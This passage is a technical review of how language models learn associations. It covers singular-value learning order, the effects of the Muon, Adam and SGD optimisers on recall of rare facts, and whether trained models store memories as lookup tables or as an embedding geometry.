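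Many score matrices separate possible from impossible tokens, and the penalty selects among them. A singular pattern of strength $\sigma$ in $L$ can have strength $p$ in $W$ and $q$ in $H$ for any $pq = \sigma$. The cost $\tfrac12(p^2 + q^2)$ is lowest when both are $\sqrt\sigma$, and it then equals $\sigma$. The total cost is therefore the sum of the singular values of $L$, and training favours the matrix with the smallest sum that still keeps a fixed gap. If its SVD is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the embeddings point in the directions

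$$W \propto U\,\Sigma^{1/2} R, \qquad H \propto R^\top \Sigma^{1/2}\, V^\top,$$

where $R$ is an arbitrary rotation.

Finding this optimal matrix takes a lot of computation, so $\tilde S$ is used instead, though this substitution has been proved valid only for symmetric cases. Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on a four-layer transformer with a 104-word vocabulary and about 400 distinct contexts, which they trained until its loss was within about $10^{-4}$ of the minimum. The similarities between its embeddings closely matched the predicted ones. Contexts with the same set of possible next words had nearly parallel vectors, even when the frequencies of those words differed.

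The corpus matrices that describe the first steps of training contain frequencies, but the centred support matrix that describes the end of training does not. We need an account of the training in between to connect them.

### Plants and animals first, felines later

Zhao and Thrampoulidis noticed that the model with free context vectors is a two-layer linear network. Its input is a one-hot vector $e_j$ that identifies the context, and its output is $WHe_j$. One-hot vectors are orthonormal, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues requires. If the loss is the squared difference between $WH$ and $\tilde S$, each singular pattern grows along its own S-shaped curve. In the limit of very small starting weights, the curve becomes a sudden jump, which occurs at a time proportional to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the pattern's singular value.

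Their example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with more subjects than the four above. The matrix $\tilde S$ has six non-zero singular values. The largest belongs to a pattern that separates plants, such as "apple" and "tulip", from animals, such as "dog" and "shark". The next pattern separates mammals from other animals, such as "trout" and "eagle". The fourth pattern, combined with these two, picks out the felines. The theory therefore predicts that a model first learns to tell animals from plants, then to recognise mammals, and later to recognise felines.

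A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences also learned broad distinctions before fine ones. By epoch 20 it had learned which contexts are followed by an animal and which by a plant. Between epochs 40 and 200 it learned narrower classes, such as the contexts that fit only things that live in water. The measurements group contexts by their possible continuations and do not show when each singular pattern was learned, so they are evidence for the order of learning but not for the $1/\sigma$ law.

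A sharper test uses images of handwritten digits from four classes, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The singular values are 3.16 for the difference between the two common classes, 2.35 for that between the common and rare classes, and 1 for that between the two rare classes. By step 13, a small convolutional network could tell the common classes apart but still misclassified the rare ones. By step 55 it confused only the rare classes with each other, and by step 60 it made no errors.

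Zhao and Thrampoulidis also made all the singular values equal in the squared-loss model by giving each example of a common class less weight. The model then learned all the patterns at the same time. This is the best evidence that the singular values cause the learning order, since the classes and labels stayed the same, but it comes from a simplified model, not a transformer.

### Why single directions rarely have a meaning

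The patterns are less tidy in real text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built $\tilde S$ from 10,000 frequent contexts and 1,000 words of TinyStories, and did the same for WikiText-2. Most individual singular directions had no human-readable meaning. For example, the words at one end of the second direction formed no recognisable category in either dataset.

Combinations of directions worked better. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took the four to seven strongest directions and grouped words by whether their coordinates were positive or negative, so five directions give up to 32 groups. Some groups in TinyStories consisted of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions or proper names, and some in WikiText-2 consisted of months, numbers or units. Adding directions refined the groups. In TinyStories, the signs of the first two coordinates identified verbs, the third separated past from present tense,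 and the fifth separated "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs.

The four living things show how this can happen. Because the canary–salmon and oak–rose patterns have the same singular value, 1, the SVD may return any rotation of them. One such rotation includes a direction that is positive for the canary and the oak and negative for the salmon and the rose. This direction means nothing by itself, but its sign and the sign of the animal–plant direction together identify every item. For example, the canary is positive on both, while the salmon is positive on the animal–plant direction and negative on the mixed one. The second direction in the paper's own example is similarly mixed. It separates warm-blooded from aquatic among animal attributes, and growing roots from reproducing with pollen among plant attributes.

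Contexts and words with the same signs are also related. Contexts ending in "want to" or "have to" had the same signs as infinitives, and contexts ending in "was so" or "was very" had the same signs as adjectives. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the support matrix was too large to compute, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis used the singular directions of the model's unembedding matrix instead. They again found interpretable groups, with more varied meanings than in the small collections. GPT-2's strongest directions therefore contain such information, but this does not test whether they match those of $\tilde S$.

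The evidence for the grouping is also informal. Only some sign patterns gave coherent groups. Zhao and Thrampoulidis judged the groups by looking at each one's most typical words, and they displayed results for the numbers of directions that gave the clearest groups. An ordinary clustering method applied to the same directions also recovered past-tense verbs and proper names. So the strongest directions together separate grammatical classes, but the signs may have no special role.

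### What changes under cross-entropy

Language models train on cross-entropy, and for that loss the S-shaped curves are only an analogy. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, worked out how far it holds in the simplest case, where each context has one correct token and all the tokens are equally common. With a special set of starting directions, and a number of tokens that is a power of two, the singular vectors stay fixed during training and only the singular values $a_i$ change. After a rescaling, they follow

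$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = a_i\,\frac{b_i(a)}{D(a)},$$

where $b_i$ and $D$ depend on all the singular values together. While the scores are small, this reduces to $\dot a_i = a_i(1 - a_i)$, which is the S-shaped curve again. Training soon leaves this range. The singular values then influence one another, and they never level off, because the loss keeps falling as the scores grow. Growth slows exponentially instead, so a model that starts with some patterns far too weak can remain for a very long time in a state where they are nearly absent.

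Garrod and colleagues could not test the order of learning, because all the singular values of the data are equal in their balanced case. The evidence for unequal singular values under cross-entropy is a simulation by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, in which the learned singular values that ended up largest also began to grow first. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes it as an open question whether learning is always sequential when all the patterns interact.

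Using $\tilde S$ as the target from the start also gives the wrong initial growth rates for the free model. When the scores are near zero, the cross-entropy gradient has the same form as the centred bigram matrix, with whole contexts in place of single tokens. Its entry for token $z$ and context $j$ is $\pi_j\,(p(z|j) - 1/N)$, where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of the context. The singular values of this matrix set the initial growth rates. For the living things, if all contexts and all possible continuations are equally common, the ratio of the animal–plant singular value to the canary–salmon one falls from 1.73 to 1.22, because "The organism that moves is" divides its probability between two animals. If the contexts about flying and swimming were more than about 1.4 times as common as the others, the model would begin to separate the canary from the salmon before it separated animals from plants.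 The support matrix cannot predict this reversal because it contains no frequencies.

The theory also assumes that the embedding dimension $d$ is at least as large as the rank of $\tilde S$, which can be almost as large as the vocabulary. Language models usually have far fewer embedding dimensions than tokens in their vocabulary. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a narrower model learns the $d$ strongest patterns. The results of a squared-loss simulation with $d = 3$ were consistent with this, as we would expect from the theorem on narrow hidden layers. Unlike squared loss, cross-entropy does not require the model to reproduce $\tilde S$, so a model that lacks the weaker patterns may still predict many of the right tokens. For example, the memory for "New York" and "Hong Kong" had two correct associations but only one non-zero singular value.

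### Structure without shared continuations

The most serious assumption is that every context has its own free vector. In the free model, two contexts can have similar vectors only if they share possible next tokens. Most long contexts occur once in the training data, so they have a single next token. Two such contexts with different next tokens have nothing in common in $\tilde S$, even if they are similar in meaning. If all the tokens are equally common, the theory predicts that training ends with every pair of different tokens equally far apart, an arrangement called neural collapse.

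In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) tested this on artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 contexts consists of a unique identification number, a colour such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The next token is one of eight labels, such as "red-circle" or "blue-star". Each context has only one possible next token, so in the support matrix a red circle is no more similar to a red square than to a blue star.

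Transformers nevertheless arranged the contexts by shared colour and shape early in training. At epoch 30, contexts that shared more attributes had more similar vectors in the largest model, and in some models the correlation came close to 1. By epoch 10,000, this structure had faded and the vectors had moved towards the equal spacing that the theory predicts. The largest models showed both the early structure and its later loss most clearly, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the early stage. The result also held when the comparison excluded pairs of contexts with the same label.

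A linear calculation shows where the structure comes from. Zhao and colleagues replaced the transformer with a model that adds up the embeddings of the input tokens and rescales the sum to length one. Suppose that each label has $m$ contexts, and let $B$ be the table of which attributes belong to which label, so that $B^\top B$ counts the attributes that two labels share. From a nearly neutral start, the first gradient step changes the context vectors approximately in proportion to

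$$C\,(I + m\,B^\top B),$$

where $C$ subtracts the average over the labels. The identity term comes from the identification numbers, each of which occurs in only one context. The other term comes from the colour and shape embeddings, which receive gradients from many contexts at once.

For two colours and four shapes, $B^\top B$ has eigenvalue 4 for the difference between colours, 2 for differences between shapes, and 0 for patterns specific to one combination of colour and shape. With $m = 5$, the first step changes these patterns in the ratio 21:11:1. This order comes from the overlap between inputs, since the labels contain none. The free model excludes that overlap by construction. Equal spacing requires the combination-specific patterns to become as strong as the others, which takes much longer.

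The two other languages were closer to English. In one, the subject's class and the verb's class together determine the object, and some verb classes are much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a tree structure that determines which earlier token sets the next token's category. Both showed the same early rise and later decline, but the decline was weaker in the bracketed language, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept much of the structure to the end.

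The early stage is more likely than the fading to occur in real language models. These transformers trained for thousands of passes over the same data, whereas language models train on most of their text about once, and their training may stop long before any collapse. In the simplified model, the fading also depends on the rescaling to length one, without which the structure by colour and shape remains at the end of training.

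### Evidence from pretraining

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unembedding matrices of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, simple classifiers became able to recognise broad word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the unembedding vectors. This agrees with the idea that broad categories are learned early, though the paper did not compare the timing with the singular values of any table of text statistics. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) offers older evidence that fits more loosely, reporting that a recurrent language model learned parts of speech before topics.

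The linear theory also predicts that a pattern should have the same strength in the context vectors and the unembeddings throughout training. In Pythia, patterns seem to develop earlier in the context vectors. After 1,000 steps, Pythia-1B followed "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". When He and colleagues scored the same context vector with the finished model's unembeddings, "are" scored higher than "is". Classifiers could also detect from the context vectors whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's predictions showed it. This does not refute the theory, because a classifier can detect a pattern that is still too weak to change the prediction.

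He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. A higher rate made the matrix develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The linear theory predicts the earlier development. If one factor learns $c$ times as fast, the early growth rate of every pattern rises from $2s$ to $2s\sqrt c$, so a fourfold learning rate doubles that rate without changing the order in which the patterns are learned.

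### Where attention is missing

Neither the support matrix nor the model that adds up token embeddings contains attention. The free model assigns a vector to each training context but does not show how a transformer could compute it, and it has no vector for a new context, which is where copying from context is mainly useful. In the recall tasks, the delay before an induction head appeared grew with the length of the context and the number of pairs in it. The singular values of $\tilde S$ cannot explain this because they do not depend on where in a context the relevant token is.

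Adding embeddings gives a vector for any combination of known tokens but ignores their order. In the bracketed language, a transformer has to use the brackets to work out which earlier token matters, and category structure peaked later there than in the simpler languages. Learning where to attend may have caused the delay, but neither linear model can represent that step.

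## How does the optimiser change which associations are remembered?

The learning order in the linear theory comes from gradient descent, which changes the weights by the gradient times a step size. Most language models are trained with other optimisers. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, and Muon rescales the gradient along its singular directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* names DeepSeek-V4 as a model trained with Muon. Given the same gradient, models trained with these methods learn rare associations at very different speeds.

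### Token frequencies as singular values

Suppose a memory has to learn $N$ facts, each with its own answer. Fact $i$ has frequency $p_i$, input vector $u_i$ and output vector $v_i$, and the vectors in each set are orthonormal. By the first lemma of Bietti and colleagues, the negative gradient at $W = 0$ is

$$G = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)\,u_i^\top,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average output vector, which makes no difference to the softmax. The remaining sum, $\sum_i p_i\, v_i u_i^\top$, is already an SVD, because its terms are orthogonal. Its singular values are the frequencies of the facts, so a gradient step stores each fact in proportion to how common it is.

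### One memory under gradient descent

Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, followed such a memory through the rest of training. With only two possible outputs, one number per input is enough, the margin $m$ by which the right output's score exceeds the wrong one's. Under gradient flow from zero,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2p}{1 + e^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m + e^m = 1 + 2pt .$$

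The margin grows in proportion to $pt$ at first, and later only as $\log(2pt)$, because the remaining error shrinks as the margin grows. A rare token therefore catches up in relative terms:

| Time | Margin at frequency 0.9 | Margin at frequency 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 9.9 |

The ratio of the two margins tends to one, so a memory with enough room eventually stores all its associations about equally strongly. But the rare token always takes 90 times as long as the frequent one to reach a given margin.

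Overlapping inputs make the early stage less orderly. Let two inputs have dot product $\alpha$ and different correct outputs. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the first margin by

$$\Delta m_1 = 2\eta\left(\frac{p_1}{1+e^{m_1}} - \frac{\alpha\, p_2}{1+e^{m_2}}\right),$$

and the second by the same expression with the indices swapped. If $\alpha p_1$ exceeds $p_2$, the first step pushes the rarer input towards the wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.95$, frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, and $\eta = 10$, the first three steps are:

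| Step | Margin, common input | Margin, rare input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 5.1 | −4.6 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −2.9 | 0.75 |

The loss spikes because the common input overwrites the rare one, whose large error then dominates the next step. Cabannes and colleagues prove that the spikes are harmless in this setting because the difference between the margins stays bounded while their sum keeps growing, so both margins eventually become positive at any step size. Large steps also speed up the later logarithmic stage. In a small transformer trained on the trigger task, larger steps caused more spikes but led to a lower final loss.

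The result requires enough dimensions to keep the inputs linearly independent. With three inputs in two dimensions, Cabannes and colleagues found cases in which the matrix that minimises the cross-entropy loss gets the most frequent association wrong, although another matrix would make fewer errors. The model can then learn the frequent tokens first and lose them later, as errors on rare tokens come to dominate the gradient.

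### Muon's update

If the gradient has the SVD $G = \sum_r \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^\top$, gradient descent adds $\eta G$ to the weights. Muon adds

$$\eta \sum_r a_r b_r^\top ,$$

with every non-zero singular value replaced by 1. In practice Muon first averages the gradient over recent steps, which the theories below leave out. It also avoids computing an SVD. Instead it applies a polynomial to the matrix about five times, which moves the singular values towards 1 without making them exactly equal.

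Suppose three facts have frequencies 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, with orthonormal vectors and 1,000 possible answers. The singular values of the first gradient are these frequencies. The table compares one step of each method, with the step size chosen so that the most common fact reaches a probability of 0.99.

| Singular value of the gradient | Strength after gradient descent | Probability of the right answer | Strength after Muon | Probability of the right answer |
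|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 0.99 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.003 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 11.5 | 0.99 |

After the gradient descent step, the model's probability for the rarest fact is still close to chance. But the right answer ranks first for all three facts, because orthogonal facts do not interfere with each other.

In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the orthogonal case to many steps. With $K$ facts and a step size of 1, the loss on fact $j$, which has frequency $p_j$, falls as $1/(p_j t)$ under gradient descent. Under Muon it falls as $K e^{-t}$, whatever the fact's frequency. Ignoring constants, a fact with frequency 0.0001 among 10,000 needs about a million steps of gradient descent to reach a loss of 0.01, but only about 14 steps of Muon. This comparison overstates Muon's advantage, because Muon's updates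 stay the same size while the gradient shrinks. Gradient descent would also speed up with a growing step size, though it would still learn the common facts before the rare ones.

The gap is smaller when some training labels are wrong, because the best scores are then finite. When the frequency of the $i$th group of facts falls as $i^{-\beta}$, Li, Wang and colleagues prove that Muon's excess loss falls as $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, while gradient descent's falls no faster than $1/T^{1-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1.5$, halving the excess loss takes about 1.4 times as many steps with Muon and at least 8 times as many with gradient descent.

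### Rare facts in language models

Adam is the more relevant comparison for language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison directly in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on web text for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the full improvement |
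|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 45% |
| First feed-forward matrix | 3.717 | 58% |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, output and both feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices but gain far less from Muon. Results were similar for a model with gated feed-forward layers and for another with 700 million parameters. Earlier work had found that models store facts in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, so Wang and colleagues conclude that Muon helps most where the model stores its associations.

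That explanation is incomplete, because the key-query matrices in the induction head of Bietti and colleagues are also associative memories. Muon made the singular values of the query and key matrices more even too, but this did little to reduce the loss. The pairs in these matrices may differ less in frequency, leaving less imbalance to correct, but the experiment did not test this.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model of the same size to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. Muon, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum all learned the facts about the frequent people almost perfectly. On the rare people, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices greatly improved performance on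 rare people, while using it only for the query and key matrices helped little.

The theory covers a single memory with orthonormal vectors and two groups of facts. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 facts make up 80% of the data, so that each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. When one step of gradient descent brings the common facts to a probability of 0.99, the rare ones reach only about 0.0002. With Muon, the rare facts also reach almost 0.99. Adam without its running averages uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and its result depends on the embeddings. With some orthonormal embeddings it learns the facts as evenly as Muon does, but with others it learns some facts much less well than the rest.

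To support the assumption of orthogonality, Wang and colleagues measured the vectors for 3,000 facts inside Llama 3 and found average angles close to 90 degrees. But an average can hide clusters of similar facts, where we would expect the most interference.

### More facts than dimensions

Orthogonal vectors also limit a memory to $d$ facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* uses random vectors instead, so that the number of facts can approach the $d^2$ limit. The $i$-th most common fact has frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$. The main theorem covers a single optimiser step from zero weights.

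Under gradient descent, fact $i$ gets a signal of about $i^{-\alpha}$. The few most common facts add noise of about $1/\sqrt d$ to every score, because random vectors overlap by that amount. The signal exceeds this noise only for facts up to rank $d^{1/(2\alpha)}$. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti found the same limit for a memory weighted by frequency.

Muon shrinks the most common facts relative to the rest. Most of the gradient's singular values are of order $d^{-\alpha}$ or smaller, and raising them to order 1 multiplies the signal of a rare fact by about $d^\alpha$. The noise in the scores remains about $1/\sqrt d$. Recall therefore works as long as

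$$d^\alpha\, i^{-\alpha} \gtrsim d^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad i \lesssim d^{\,1 + 1/(2\alpha)} .$$

For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, ignoring constants and logarithms, one step of gradient descent stores about $1{,}000^{1/3} = 10$ facts, and one step of Muon stores about $1{,}000^{4/3} = 10{,}000$. These numbers show only how the two methods scale. Taken literally, the logarithmic factor in Muon's guarantee would reduce 10,000 to less than one. In simulations with 100,000 facts, the measured exponents agreed with the theory.

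This is as good as one step of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss and usually takes far more computation. The match depends on the embeddings being spread evenly over all directions. In the paper's simulations, Muon lost some capacity when some directions were much stronger than others, but Newton's method did not. Trained embeddings are also uneven, so Muon's advantage in a real model is probably smaller than the theorem suggests.

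### Batch size

A batch of $B$ examples is unlikely to contain facts of rank much above $B^{1/\alpha}$, so no optimiser can reliably learn those facts from it. SGD reaches its own limit at a batch size of about $\sqrt d$, and larger batches then store nothing more in that step. Muon continues to improve up to about $d^{\alpha + 1/2}$. For the same $d$ and $\alpha$, again ignoring constants and logarithms, one step stores:

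| Batch size | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

This agrees with reports that Muon's advantage over other optimisers is largest with large batches. But a transformer experiment in the same paper gave a different result. When two-layer models had to copy from context and some tokens were much rarer than others, Muon reached near-perfect accuracy at a smaller batch size than SGD or Adam. The paper attributes this to differences in the task and the optimisers, but leaves the explanation open. As the token frequencies became more uneven, Adam's accuracy on evenly distributed test data fell sharply, while Muon's changed little.

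### Why the advantage comes early

To follow more steps, the paper makes a simplifying assumption. Once the model has learned a fact, the fact drops out of the gradient, and facts it has not learned contribute at full strength. If $t$ steps store about $d^{e_t}$ facts, then with large batches Muon has

$$e_t = 2 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\Big)^t .$$

The exponent for SGD rises by $1/(2\alpha)$ per step until it reaches 1. After that, both methods follow the same rule, $e_{t+1} = \frac1\alpha + \big(1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\big)e_t$. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the exponents are:

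| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| SGD | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.70 |

SGD stays exactly three steps behind, and both exponents approach 2, the capacity limit. The gap between the exponents closes because the most common unlearned facts dominate the gradient only at the start. After about $d$ facts have dropped out of the gradient, the remaining facts have more similar frequencies. The gradient's singular values are then also more similar, so equalising them changes little. From then on, the combined noise of all the facts still to be learned limits both methods.

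SGD keeps up only if its step size grows during training, and the paper reports that this schedule is numerically unstable, especially for large $\alpha$. With an ordinary schedule, the gap would probably last longer. The assumption about learned facts is also a heuristic, though simulations of Muon without it matched the predicted exponents fairly well, except at small $\alpha$ and after many steps. The paper cites a language-model training benchmark in which Muon's lead over Adam similarly narrowed in longer runs.

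### Subjects and relations

In the factual recall task of Nichani and colleagues, gradient flow takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long to learn the $S$ subjects as the $R$ relations, while an idealised Muon takes about equally long for both. *Muon Learns Facts Better* traces the difference to the output-value matrix. The gradient of this matrix is the sum of a subject part and a relation part, which use orthogonal inputs and outputs. The singular values within each part are equal, but those of the relation part are larger at first. Muon gives both parts the same strength. The gradient of the key-query matrix has rank one in this model, so Muon only rescales it. Even so, the two learning times become similar, both growing as $(SR)^{1/4}$. Muon also reaches high accuracy sooner, because the time it needs to reduce the error to $\delta$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, compared with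 roughly $1/\delta$ for gradient flow.

For the Adam-like method, which takes the sign of each gradient entry, the result depends on the embeddings. Li, Di and colleagues compared eight sets of orthonormal embeddings, made from one-hot vectors and from vectors whose entries all have the same size. Rotating the embeddings from one set to another doesn't affect gradient flow or Muon, because rotations preserve singular values. But it changes the individual entries of the gradient, including their signs. Depending on the set, subjects took about as long to learn as relations, longer by a factor of up to $\sqrt R$, or less time by a factor of up to $\sqrt S$. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, those factors are 4 and 8, ignoring logarithmic factors.

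They also trained a Pythia model with 35 million parameters on 49,152 facts about 8,192 fictional people. Errors about the person hardly fell before step 10,000 with SGD, but fell much earlier with Muon, and Adam was in between. Errors about the attribute were much smaller than errors about the person for all three optimisers, so Muon shortened the stage of plausible wrong answers without removing it. After step 30,000 the three models had similar accuracy, so in this experiment the optimiser mainly changed how soon the model learned the facts.

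### What is lost when everything is learned at once

The gradual order in which gradient descent learns patterns can also be useful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* compares Muon with gradient descent on the two-layer linear network, where gradient descent learns the strongest singular patterns of the data first. Under an idealised Muon, a pattern's strength in each of the two matrices grows at a constant rate of 1, so its strength in the whole network at time $t$ is $t^2$ until it reaches its final value $s$. All patterns grow together, and each finishes at time $\sqrt s$, so the weakest finish first.

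For the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the network finishes learning the distinctions within animals and within plants at time 1, the distinction between animals and plants at 1.32, and the pattern that all four share at 1.63. Gradient descent temporarily raises the score for a salmon's ability to fly, but here the score falls to −0.26 before returning to zero, because the network learns what distinguishes a salmon from a canary before it has finished learning what they have in common.

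Learning the common part first can help a model generalise. In one experiment, a linear network had to translate four numbers from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats through a shared hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. SGD also got the other 35 combinations right, and its hidden layer had approximate rank 4, the true dimension of the task. The simplified Muon learned a hidden layer of much higher rank and did poorly on those 35 combinations.

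The same thing happened in a two-layer transformer that learned to count in circles from 1 to 8 with different step lengths. The training data included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. On a step of −2, the model trained with SGD did nearly as well as on a step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly. The SGD model relied mainly on one of its two attention heads, while the Muon model used both more equally.

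The paper's third test involves a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. Each image of a handwritten digit had an extra pixel whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. When the pixel was brighter, the result reversed, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. Learning the strongest pattern first therefore helps only when that pattern generalises.

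These results don't contradict those on rare facts. A rare fact usually can't be inferred from common ones, so a model loses little by storing it separately. In the counting task, a model does better by applying one rule to different cases. Li, Di and colleagues point out that their theorems concern recall of training facts, while the format task tests new combinations. Ordinary text requires a model both to recall facts and to handle new combinations.

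The evidence against Muon comes from small artificial tasks, and mostly from comparisons with SGD, which nobody yet knows how to use stably for large language models. The paper also tests two ways to restore the lost order in the counting task. Presenting the training data in a planned order did not help Muon generalise, but making the weights learn in a set order did.

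## Does a trained model store a lookup table or a geometry?

Most of the theory so far fixes the token embeddings at random or orthogonal values and trains only the matrices between them, but real training also changes the embeddings. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that training the embeddings changes the kind of memory that forms. In their experiments, models that memorised arbitrary pairs tended to store them in the arrangement of the embeddings rather than in a separate table.

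They represent the facts as a graph, such as a map of which countries border which. Each node is a token, and an edge joins two nodes if one follows the other in the training data. Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score of $v$ as the next token after $u$, and $\Phi(u)$ the embedding of $u$. An associative memory in the sense used so far, a lookup table, computes

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(u,v)\in E} \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top,$$

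where $E$ is the set of edges. With nearly orthogonal embeddings, the score is about 1 for an edge and about 0 for any other pair. The embeddings themselves contain no information about the graph. In its simplest form, a geometric memory has no $W$:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v).$$

Here training arranges the embeddings so that their inner products reflect closeness in the graph, including between nodes that never occurred together.

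A small graph shows the difference. Take a root with two arms, A and B, of three nodes each, and give every node one coordinate:

| Leaf A | Middle A | First A | Root | First B | Middle B | Leaf B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

Suppose a model at the root has to take the first step towards leaf A. Multiplying leaf A's coordinate by that of the first node on arm A gives 0.5, and multiplying it by that of the first node on arm B gives −0.5, so the model can choose arm A with one comparison. In the lookup table, both scores are zero because the leaf is not adjacent to either node. The model would have to look up the leaf's neighbour and then that node's neighbour.

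### Finding the first step towards an unseen leaf

This graph is a tiny path-star, a root with several separate arms of equal length. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed path-star tasks to make models trained on next-token prediction fail. In their version, each prompt lists the edges of a new graph, and transformers choose an arm at random even when the graph is small.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph, whose edges the model had to memorise in its weights. Prompted with a leaf, the model had to produce the path from the root to it. Training included the paths to 75% of the leaves. For the other leaves, it included every edge on the path but not the path itself.

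Only the first step is hard, because each later node is the only onward neighbour of the one before it. The researchers therefore also trained models on the first step alone. A model that stored a lookup table would have to compose up to ten lookups, from the leaf back to the start of its arm, with no training signal for the steps in between. A composition with one wrong lookup does no better than a random one, so the loss doesn't fall as the model gets close to the right composition, and the search should take time exponential in the length of the path. This argument is intuitive and hasn't been proved for this task. The existing proofs of hardness concern other compositions, and most show only that some function in a class is hard to learn.

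Transformers nevertheless chose the right first step for unseen leaves with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. With 10,000 arms, a random guess is right 0.01% of the time. Mamba models, which do not use attention, also succeeded. A model that worked back from the leaf would be expected to learn the nodes in reverse order, but neither type did so when trained on whole paths.

With frozen embeddings, the same transformer failed even after 50,000 passes over the data. This supports the idea that composing lookups is hard, although one failed set-up can't prove it. An informal online reproduction, *Geometric Memory*, found the same contrast on the first step, with 100% accuracy for trained embeddings and 33% for frozen ones. It adds only a little evidence, because its models got no complete paths right in those runs and its test on a larger graph ended early.

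As expected, a leaf's trained embedding was also more similar to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms.

### Four explanations and their tests

The same arrangement of embeddings appeared in models trained only on edges, so it can form without path-finding examples. When fine-tuned on the first step, such a model briefly reached high accuracy on unseen leaves, before further fine-tuning damaged it.

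Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether models learn a geometry because they have no room for a lookup table. They used four tiny graphs: a path-star, a 4×4 grid, a 15-node cycle and an irregular graph. With frozen embeddings and one trainable matrix between them, the same architectures memorised all the edges, so a lookup table does fit. A geometry also appeared in a model with 512 dimensions, trained without weight decay or dropout.

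The argument from capacity is looser for the large graphs. The paper compares the number of edges with the square of the embedding dimension, but the exact thresholds for random vectors allow only about 10,000 pairs in a 384 × 384 matrix, and the largest graphs have more edges than that. However, the models have twelve layers, so their matrices together should have more than enough capacity.

The tiny graphs provide evidence against a third possibility, that gradient descent finds the geometry sooner. The lookup table formed in two steps, while the geometry took about 100 steps on the path-star and about 200 in a wider set of runs. One gradient step writes the outer products of a lookup table, whereas the geometry has to combine information from many edges. The comparison is not quite even, because the two-step result used frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, at which the geometry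 did not form at all. The result still shows that a lookup table is not hard to find.

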